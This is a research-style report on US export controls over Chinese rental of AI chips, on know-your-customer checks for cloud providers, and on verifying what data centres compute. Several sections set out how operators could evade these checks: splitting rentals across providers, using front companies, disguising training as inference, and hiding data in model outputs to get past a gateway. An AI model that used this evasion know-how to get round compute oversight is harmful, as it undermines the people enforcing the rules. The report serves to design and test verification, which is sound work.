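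In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. If it asks sensible questions and a customer deceives it, BIS will find it harder to show a violation. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership.

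The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes it as a limit on computing supplied to "companies", and the plural suggests that several Chinese tenants' shares count together. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from other customers'.

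The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre starts out with European customers and later rents more than the permitted capacity to Chinese ones, its owner or operator then needs a licence. The control covers chips even when they are built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but weaker for one that already has all the servers it wants.

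Commercial recommender systems need no licence. This exception is hard to police through customer checks because large online shops and social media companies also develop language models. A provider may know who its tenant is but would still have to recognise the workload to tell whether 5,000 chips are being used to rank videos or train a language model.

The rule does not seem to cover American data centres. It requires a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is targeting computing power in "foreign data centers". A Chinese company could apparently still rent chips that an American provider bought and installed in California. But US prosecutors have jurisdiction over such a provider, and the government could extend the rule to it later.

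### Objections and early effects

The comment period is still open, so industry has not yet made its full case. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. It also describes some of the rule's assertions about whether earlier data centres for Chinese customers were legal as "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have good reason to object if BIS now treats that business as a violation.

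The rule is already hurting cloud providers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of those deals may go ahead once BIS issues licences. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference abroad.

Some chips intended for Chinese tenants are now for sale. Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers are offering thousands of B300s. A vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sells to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026). If smugglers buy the surplus, the remote-access rule will have replaced lawful rentals with unlawful shipments.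 That would be worse for enforcement in one respect, because a cloud provider can end a tenant's access in minutes, but nobody can recall a server from China.

Congress may add to the rule, though none of the three chip bills proposed for the defence package is mainly about renting. Location or inventory checks under the Chip Security Act would not flag rented servers, because the servers would be where they are supposed to be. In January 2026, the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips even when no chips are exported.

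### How know-your-customer checks developed

Researchers proposed KYC rules for AI computing well before BIS restricted chip rentals. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing, keep records, and report risky cases to the government. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month, told the Commerce Department to draft reporting requirements for cloud providers with foreign customers.

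In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, defined as anyone with at least a 25% stake or substantial control. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks, and to report foreign customers training large models that could assist cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

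Under a voluntary scheme from October 2024, foreign data centres could apply for advance approval to receive chips without a licence for each shipment, and BIS could ask them for detailed information about their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This gave honest operators a reason to disclose their customers, but operators who wanted to hide theirs could choose not to apply.

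The 2024 draft and the 2026 rule cover largely different providers. The draft would have made American companies identify their foreign customers but left Chinese companies free to rent. The 2026 rule restricts what Chinese companies may rent, mainly from data centres outside the United States, and leaves exporters and operators to work out how to identify those companies.

### What a provider can find out

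A provider must first establish that the customer exists. It can collect registration papers, check them against the official company register, and verify the identity of whoever signs the contract. It can also compare the names with government blacklists. Malaysia's investment authority is telling every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed or the six other companies listed with it, according to Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026). Blacklists are easy to use, but they do not cover newly registered companies.

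Next the provider has to trace the owners, which is sometimes simple. VSTECS, a technology wholesaler with Nvidia distributors in four Southeast Asian countries, disclosed in its stock exchange filings that a Chinese state-controlled company owns part of it, according to Faisal's *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* (2026). Nobody accuses VSTECS of breaking export rules. A provider would not even need to examine its shareholders, because its headquarters are in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. The real owner of a private company is much harder to trace when a nominee holds the shares, because the nominee's name may be the only one on the register.

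Payment can reveal a backer missing from the ownership records. Deutscher reports that Agencia Comercial Spirits made a profit of $609,000 last year, and its $120 million server lease costs about 200 times that. A careful provider would ask where the money was coming from and what the company planned to do with the servers. The answer could be honest, such as a loan and a plan to rent the servers to others, but the provider would then need to know who those others were.

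The provider's best information is about how many chips a customer rents, because it bills for them. If each server has eight chips, the lease covers 2,400 B300s, which together have at least seven times the capacity at which the BIS control begins. The number can also change after the contract starts. If a customer rents 50 chips for a year and then asks for 2,000, the provider should check the customer again, ideally before granting the request.

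Reporting is the least developed part. Banks send reports of suspicious transactions to a government office, which can connect accounts at different banks. BIS can receive tips from cloud providers, but it does not routinely receive comparable reports about their tenants. Some companies do report their clients. According to Deutscher, the server maker 2CRSi disclosed in October 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client "we ourselves had reported to the authorities".

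### Staying under the limit

A Chinese developer doesn't have to disguise itself if it rents less than the limit. Just under 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, they would perform:

760 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than twice the largest training run that Aaron Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow. It would cost about $4.1 million if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour.

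The developer could then rent the same amount from other providers. Eight of them would supply about 6,100 H100s and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, for $33 million. Training one model across eight sites is less efficient, and Epoch AI compares the loss to dividing the compute by 1.5. The run would still be equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster, above the 10^25 at which several proposed agreements would require a licence or forbid the run. Inference could be split across the sites with almost no loss of efficiency.

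Each of the eight providers would see a customer below the limit. If their data centres are independent, each provider may also be compliant, because the BIS control counts the total capacity of a data centre or linked group, not everything a customer rents worldwide. It is uncertain whether the customer's own software could make the sites "linked data centers". They would be sharing one workload, but the providers might be unconnected and unaware of it.

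Small providers make this easier. A company with only 500 H100s can't exceed the limit even by renting them all to one Chinese customer, so unless its site is linked to others, it has little reason under the new control to ask who the customer is. It may also lack the staff to trace ownership through several countries. Full checks on every customer would be a heavy burden for such a company, but if small companies were entirely exempt, a developer trying to avoid checks would know to rent from them.

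A shared reporting system could catch much of the splitting. Every provider would have to report customers renting more than a tenth of the limit, about 76 H100s, to one office, which would add up the reports. Each report would give the customer's ultimate parent, the capacity and the dates. A developer would then need about 80 providers to gather 6,100 H100s without being reported. At $2.50 an hour each, 76 H100s cost roughly $137,000 a month, so most students and small companies would never be reported.

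The office could add up rentals only under the names it received. A developer using a different front company at each of eight providers would appear as eight unrelated customers. Matching payment sources and directors as well as parent companies would make this harder to keep up, because every front would need its own money and a believable business. The office would still lack accurate records from providers in countries that refused to join and from any provider willing to file false reports.

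Customers would have legitimate objections too. A competitor who saw a list of who is renting how much computing could tell when a laboratory was preparing a large training run, and foreign companies may not want the US government to hold such a list. Each country could keep its own register and exchange only the entries that match, though this would still require a common way to identify parent companies. The reports would not have to include the customer's data, code or model.

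### When the customer is a landlord

Many tenants resell the computing power they rent, so several contracts may separate the chips' owner from whoever knows the final user.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Who rents the space and how much power they use | Who uses the servers |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | Its direct customer, the capacity and the payments | That customer's own customers |
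| Reseller | Who rents from it | What they rent elsewhere, or whether they sublet again |

Renting through a reseller makes a Chinese tenant harder to find, but it is still illegal because the BIS control covers "indirect" access. A cloud provider's contract can forbid subletting without permission, or require each reseller to run the same checks and open its records to an auditor. The auditor could then compare the capacity a reseller rents with the capacity its declared customers use. If a reseller rents 2,000 chips and its declared customers use only 300, somebody else is probably using the rest.

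None of this helps much if the reseller is part of the scheme. It can invent customers, or list a real company that has agreed to lend its name. The owner might look for technical signs, such as administrators who always log in from China, but these are weak evidence either way. An employee of a Singaporean company may be travelling in China, and an engineer in China can connect through a computer in Singapore.

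### Can the chip identify its user?

A chip cannot identify the company behind a cloud account. Attestation proves which chip is responding and what software or settings it is running. The chip has no access to company registers or bank records, and it can receive identical instructions from developers in Shanghai and Paris.

Timing replies doesn't help identify a customer either. A verifier can use timing to work out how far away a chip is because the chip holds a secret key that should never leave it, but a person has no such key. If the provider timed replies from the customer's computer, it would learn at most where that computer was, and its owner could be controlling it from another country.

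A chip could be made to work only for approved customers. The authority would check each company once and issue it a digital credential, and the chip would refuse any job without one. The authority could cancel the credential if it discovered that the company's stated owner was not the real one. But an approved company could still submit jobs for somebody else, because the chip would check only that the credential was valid. The initial check on the company would also still depend on documents and interviews.

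Hardware could do more to verify how much compute a customer uses. If each chip kept a signed record of how long it had worked under each credential, a provider could not report 300 rented chips when the true number was 2,000. The shared office could then add up a customer's use across providers without trusting every provider's figures. The records would have to survive tampering by the chip's owner, and even accurate totals would not show whether the name on an account was the real customer's.

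## Can monitors verify what a declared data centre is running?

A cloud provider may know who its tenant is but not what the tenant is computing, and an AI company that owns its chips has no provider to watch it. Suppose the operator of a known data centre with 10,000 H100s tells an authority that it uses them only to run a chatbot. The authority can check the declared work by rerunning a random sample of it, which researchers have done successfully with real models. Showing that the chips did nothing else is much harder, and nobody has yet built the equipment to do it at a large data centre.

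Rerunning declared work can expose a false description, such as training reported as inference, but it can't reveal work that the operator left out of its records. To detect omitted work, the authority must know how much the chips computed in total or what data left the building.

Most designs assume a "covert adversary", an operator that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so the checks don't have to catch every violation as long as they make discovery likely. Such an operator also won't refuse an audit, because a refusal would look like guilt.

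### Shavit's training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the main scheme, in which each chip's firmware copies the model parameters in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and keeps a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string computed from data. Anyone with the same data can recompute it, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data with the same hash.

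The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order it was used, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model). When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to the hashed parameters. The inspector then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the rerun ends close to the second checkpoint, that part of the transcript is probably genuine. Shavit adapted this step from Proof-of-Learning, a method for proving who trained a model.

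A confirmed transcript gives the inspector the run's total FLOP and the data used. An operator might report one long run as several short ones, each below the compute threshold and each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require runs to start from random parameters that the inspector can regenerate. A fine-tuning run, which starts from a trained model, would instead need a link to that model's transcript so that the inspector could add the two FLOP totals.

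Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or about 30 million H100-equivalents in total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To have a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

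Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Other researchers had already faked transcripts that passed the early Proof-of-Learning tests, and many chips in use lacked the security features needed for the logging. Later designs mostly keep the records and reruns but collect the evidence outside the chip.

### Commit, sample and rerun

In its general form, the scheme has five steps:

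1. The operator divides its work into small units, such as 100 training steps or one batch of chatbot answers, and records the inputs, software, settings and results of each.
2. It hashes every record and gives the hashes to the verifier. If it later changes a record, the hash will no longer match.
3. The verifier chooses records at random, after the operator has committed to them.
4. The operator releases those records to a facility that both sides accept, which checks them against the hashes.
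5. The facility reruns the work and compares the results.

The random choice must be unpredictable, or the operator could keep honest records only for the units it expects the verifier to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, suggests taking the random numbers from the next block of a blockchain. The verifier chooses checkpoints after each pass through the training data, so the operator can delete the rest, which can take up terabytes each for a large model.

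If 1% of an operator's records are false, a verifier who reruns the work in 300 randomly chosen records has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of reruns needed is the same whether the operator has a million records or a billion. But a forbidden run could take up much less than 1% of a large data centre's work. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be only about a third of 1% of the total. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 900 reruns, assuming that each record covers the same amount of computing and the operator falsifies every record of the forbidden run.

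Rerunning inference takes little compute. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a sample of 3,200 chatbot exchanges averaging 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Rerunning them takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100.

Random sampling is much worse at catching brief violations than longer ones. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that checking ten random steps of a 200-step training run has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are false. Each check can also involve rerunning extra steps, because the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint before the chosen step.

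Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching violations by concentrating checks on steps that looked unusual in the operator's own logs. This cut the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another when the operator had changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. The audit took 38% longer than with random checks when the operator had skipped updates, because the skipped steps rarely looked unusual. Xia and colleagues also set the sample sizes knowing where the violations were, so a real auditor could not count on those savings.

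### Why reruns give different numbers

Two honest runs of the same computation often give slightly different results because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A GPU adds many values in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests it processes together (the batch size).

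These small differences can change a chatbot's answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

If the verifier has to tolerate such differences, the operator can exploit them. It could run a cheaper version of the declared model, add undeclared requests to a batch, or hide messages in the model's choice of words.

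A verifier can measure how much honest runs differ and flag anything beyond that. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the operator and verifier use the same random numbers to choose each token, which makes more than 98% of tokens match. They score the mismatches and average the scores over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. It was less reliable at detecting a slight change to one model's settings when the honest runs came from two different types of GPU. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to training, with the reruns done in protected areas of a processor.

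A stricter response is to require the rerun to match exactly. Cankaya found that a verifier can reproduce the results of ordinary inference software exactly if it knows the chip model, the model's parameters, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes constantly, and logging it requires recording one whole number each time the model runs. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, because these programs let the GPU add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

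Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 and H100, round numbers. It reproduced the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning or trusting the same GPUs, though Cankaya expects the imitation to need at least ten times as much computing.

Other researchers change the inference software so that results no longer depend on details such as batch size or hardware. *Vosti* (2026) keeps the order of operations the same for every batch size and backs this with computer-checked proofs. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gets identical results on different hardware by using whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. But Cankaya points out that if batch size doesn't affect the results, a verifier can't use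 them to detect undeclared requests in a batch. A verifier might therefore prefer software whose results depend on batch size.

Training is harder to rerun exactly because it more often adds numbers in the order they arrive. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of operations and exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These were fine-tuning runs that changed only a small set of added parameters, a much smaller task than pre-training a leading model on thousands of chips.

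Even an exact method will sometimes fail when no one has cheated, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya warns that a cheating operator could blame such faults, while a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to test how often accidental failures occur and agree in advance how to investigate them.

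### Sensors for undeclared work

An operator could pass every rerun while training a secret model on chips that it says were idle. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total computing from power meters and similar sensors, then checking that the declared work accounts for all of it. This requires a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work should run. If the chips actually ran at 40% of their peak speed and the operator convinced the verifier that 30% was normal, the operator could use a quarter of the computing for undeclared work.

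A monitor can also compare a chip's activity with recordings of the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A program learned what the current looked like when the GPU was idle, reading prompts or generating text, and flagged everything else. It needed no examples of training, unlike programs that try to recognise training directly.

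The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The recordings used to set the monitor's alarm level are a weak point because the verifier makes them on the operator's own hardware. If they leave out a type of declared work, the monitor usually raises alarms whenever the operator does that work, so the verifier notices the mistake. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and no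 one tried to adapt the hidden training to fool the monitor.

### A gateway for all the data going in and out

A secret model is much less useful if its owner can't get it out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

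1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where someone could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a code.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the full data.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data, and a rerun must show that the declared work generates exactly that output.

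Rival governments would be unlikely to trust the same processor, since a manufacturer can make changes to a chip that are almost impossible to find. In this design, each side relies on its own devices and watches the other's. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so the operator sees everything that goes to the verifier. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that its secrets aren't leaving with them. For the random numbers in the packet headers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

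Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, so their costs are estimates. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes the operator stores about 200 bytes of packaging with every token.

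The software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The gap may be easier to close than it looks, because other groups have built packet-cleaning devices that work at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already use fast network taps to record trading.

The design depends on the gateway being the only way out, so guards and sensors have to rule out hidden radios, signals sent through power lines and people carrying out drives. The operator must also keep all the data, and reruns must be accurate. Cankaya and colleagues assume that most traffic is chatbot answers, and they do not try to block secret messages coming in.

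Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, without exact reruns, an operator could smuggle data through the gateway by hiding about 0.1 bits in each token of its answers. With 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 140 GB model in about eight hours. Exact reruns could prevent most of this leakage by removing the operator's freedom to vary the answers. The operator could still send signals by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

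A thousand bits a day is far too slow to send out a model but enough for a short message, such as the answer to a research question. The operator's staff might also use a secret model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate checks on how the chips' time is used. Cankaya's working paper adds a memory check, in which the verifier fills all unused memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at short notice. If the servers return them quickly enough, there was no room for a second model.

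Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so a gateway can enclose each small group. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so the verifier must either enclose the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links.

### How inspectors can check without seeing secrets

A company's model and training data may be worth billions of dollars, and its records contain customers' conversations. Hashes protect this information well if each one covers enough data. A verifier could identify a token that was hashed on its own by hashing all 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting about ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together, to make guessing impractical.

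The reruns need the actual data, so they have to take place somewhere neither side can spy on. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The operator's data goes in, agreed programs test it, and only the result comes out. The verifier can also bring in secret tests, which the operator can't prepare for.

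Cankaya's working paper proposes instead putting the facility inside the operator's data centre, so that the secrets never leave. The facility would contain three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data and run the same checks, and no result would leave unless all three results matched. If the checks passed, the result might be only the list of hashes checked. One remaining risk is that the verifier's cluster could be set up to give false results. Each false mismatch can leak one bit, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerate.

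Rivals may find it hard to agree on either site, because the verifier can more easily trust the neutral one and the operator can more easily trust its own. The audit by Xia and colleagues avoids this problem by letting the auditor see the model and the data. That may suit a customer checking a supplier, but not two competing governments.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs or using a shared facility. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. A model makes a pass for every token it generates, so this is far too slow for routine use.

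### Compared with inspections and self-reports

Self-reporting costs little and can begin at once, but the verifier has to trust the operator. Hashed records would improve it even before anyone builds a facility for reruns, because an operator that commits to a record today can't substitute a different one when an inspector asks next year. Shavit suggested that responsible companies start publishing hashes of their training transcripts voluntarily.

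Physical inspections could also start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but inspectors need access to the site. They can count the servers and see what is running that day. An operator who knows inspectors are coming can save the progress of a forbidden training run, stop it, and resume it after they leave. Hashed records and continuous monitoring let inspectors examine what ran in the months between visits.

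Monitoring would still require site visits, because someone has to check that no cable bypasses the gateway and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Shavit's scheme also relies on inspectors to find chips whose owners have disabled the logging.

### What exists, and how long the rest could take

Most of the individual parts work in some form, but no one has combined them in a large data centre.

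| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of inference | Exact matches on several Nvidia GPUs | GPU imitation for the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use |
| Reruns of training | Exact matches for small fine-tuning runs | Exact reruns of large pre-training runs |
| Current sensors | A test on one GPU | Tests on whole clusters and against an operator who adapts |
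| Network gateway | A software simulation, and commercial taps | A hardware prototype, and attempts by experts to defeat it |
| Shared facility for reruns | Designs | A facility that rival governments accept |

Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused work. New functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity. They conclude that the verification needed to enforce rules on what data centres compute is impossible today but would be possible after five years of serious effort.

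According to Baker and colleagues, verification would require engineers to design the taps, sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, and to build small clusters that both sides can guard. Researchers would also need ways to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work, and to detect training data or code designed to fool a partial rerun. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the technical checks.

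Building a working gateway in several months seems plausible, because so much of the hardware is already on sale. Testing it against a government's best hackers would probably take longer, and the shared facility also depends on political agreement. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Governments would have to start paying for pilot projects well before they needed the results.

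## Can training be told apart from inference?

Rerunning declared work takes detailed records and a facility that both sides trust. A sensor that recognised training from power use or network traffic would need neither. It could enforce a rule that forbids large training runs but allows inference. In experiments, such sensors recognise undisguised training about 97% of the time. They do worse when training is disguised in unfamiliar ways, and nobody has tested them against a determined state. Better sensors would not settle what counts as training, because some training now consists largely of inference.

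### What the chips do differently

Each training step has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass to calculate gradients, and an update of the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it during inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can shift the extra energy this uses but cannot avoid using it. An inspector can't apply the ratio with a power meter alone, though, because the meter doesn't show how much text the chips have processed.

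The timing of the phases is more useful. An update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model, they also slow down together while they exchange gradients. Across a whole data centre, power falls by about 30% during each exchange, roughly once a second.

Inference has two phases. Reading the prompt requires a lot of arithmetic, like the forward pass in training. Generating the answer is limited by how fast the chip can read the model from memory. Requests arrive and finish at different times, so activity in a busy chatbot service doesn't follow a regular pattern.

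| Signal | Large training run | Inference for many users | What can blur the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A regular cycle with a dip in each step | Irregular, and usually lower on average | Bulk inference jobs that run in regular batches |
| Memory traffic | A burst at each update | Steady reading while generating answers | Long prompts, which need more arithmetic |
| Links between chips | Gradients pass among all the chips | Heavy traffic only among chips sharing a copy of the model | Training methods that exchange data rarely |
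| Data leaving the site | Little until someone removes the model | A steady flow of small answers | A site that does both at once |

### Experiments on real and simulated chips

A clamp around one GPU's power cables is enough to recognise most ordinary work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one to record an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other work, and it was right 97% of the time on five-second recordings of models absent from its training data. Keeping one sample in 256 barely reduced the accuracy, so a sensor that samples much less often might be enough. However, every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, which is the easiest phase of training to recognise.

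Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in sensors, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. A classifier trained on eight of them was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. In a broader test that included disguised work, it mislabelled about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, each round of checks on 10,000 chips running only inference would wrongly flag about 300, so a verifier would have to raise the alarm threshold or wait for repeated flags.

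An agreement may allow only a meter on the power supply to the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and wrote a program that follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down, using only two readings a second. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute window, which would mean about three a day at an honest site. These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre. Its model of inference is the less certain part, because Kimpson and colleagues had no facility measurements to check it against.

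### Operators with something to hide

All three teams also tested disguised training. Accuracy on honest work says little about how a sensor would perform against an operator trying to defeat it:

| Test | Undisguised work | Hardest disguises tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected |
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine GPU models | 97.6% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
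| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected three of their four disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. For the fourth, they added a rule that checks for the power dip during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed the rule for that disguise, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the method would detect disguises nobody has thought of yet.

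Rahman and Tajdari ran a five-round contest between a classifier and an evader. New disguises could cut detection to as little as 6%, but after retraining, the classifier recognised every disguise it had seen examples of. The 43–87% range comes from the last round, in which the evader had studied how the classifier worked, so a verifier has good reason to keep its classifier secret. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%, because communication between the chips gave the classifier more evidence. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time and assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings. Preventing falsification would require tamper-resistant functions in the chips.

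The simulated meter detected more training runs the longer it monitored them. Under the most effective disguise, it detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. But 25 of the 200 simulated runs looked so much like inference that monitoring them for longer would not have helped.

A classifier may also fail on another team's recordings. Kimpson, whose current monitor learns only from declared work, tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. The one trained on disguised workloads detected the hidden training but labelled all the honest prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one hidden run. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings, which may explain some of the failures. A verifier would face similar differences at any site whose software it had not seen before.

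Disguising training makes it slower and requires more computing, which matters less to some operators than to others. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28–69%. In a test on a very small model, the disguise that worked best against the simulated meter needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such overheads make evasion unviable for the largest training runs. That may be true of a company racing its competitors, but a government with 10,000 H100s could accept a 69% slowdown and finish a 10^25 FLOP run in a little over three months instead of one.

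*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes an adversary of this kind and estimates that a state could make training imitate the power use of inference with perhaps a 20% loss of speed. The measured slowdowns are larger than that guess, but the researchers who measured them had far less time and money than a state would.

Total energy use is even weaker evidence than the pattern of power use over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Strict extra conditions, including reruns of the declared work, reduced it to 0.059.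 If the same fraction applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the uncertainty would equal the capacity of 5,900 chips.

Kimpson's own monitor raises an alarm when a chip does undeclared work, whether or not that work is training. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update. This suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, because any alarm is then a reason to inspect. But the monitor needs recordings of declared work that cover several days. In one test, when the recordings came from a single session, it flagged 29% of honest inference on other days.

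### When inference is part of training

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are inference, so the machines making them would look like inference servers to any sensor. In the INTELLECT-2 run, these attempts took four times as much computing as the updates to the model.

A rule that counted only the updates would miss most of the compute in such a run. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP on updates, a developer with the same ratio could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total without breaking the rule. The ratio varies between projects, and one run is not enough to say what is typical.

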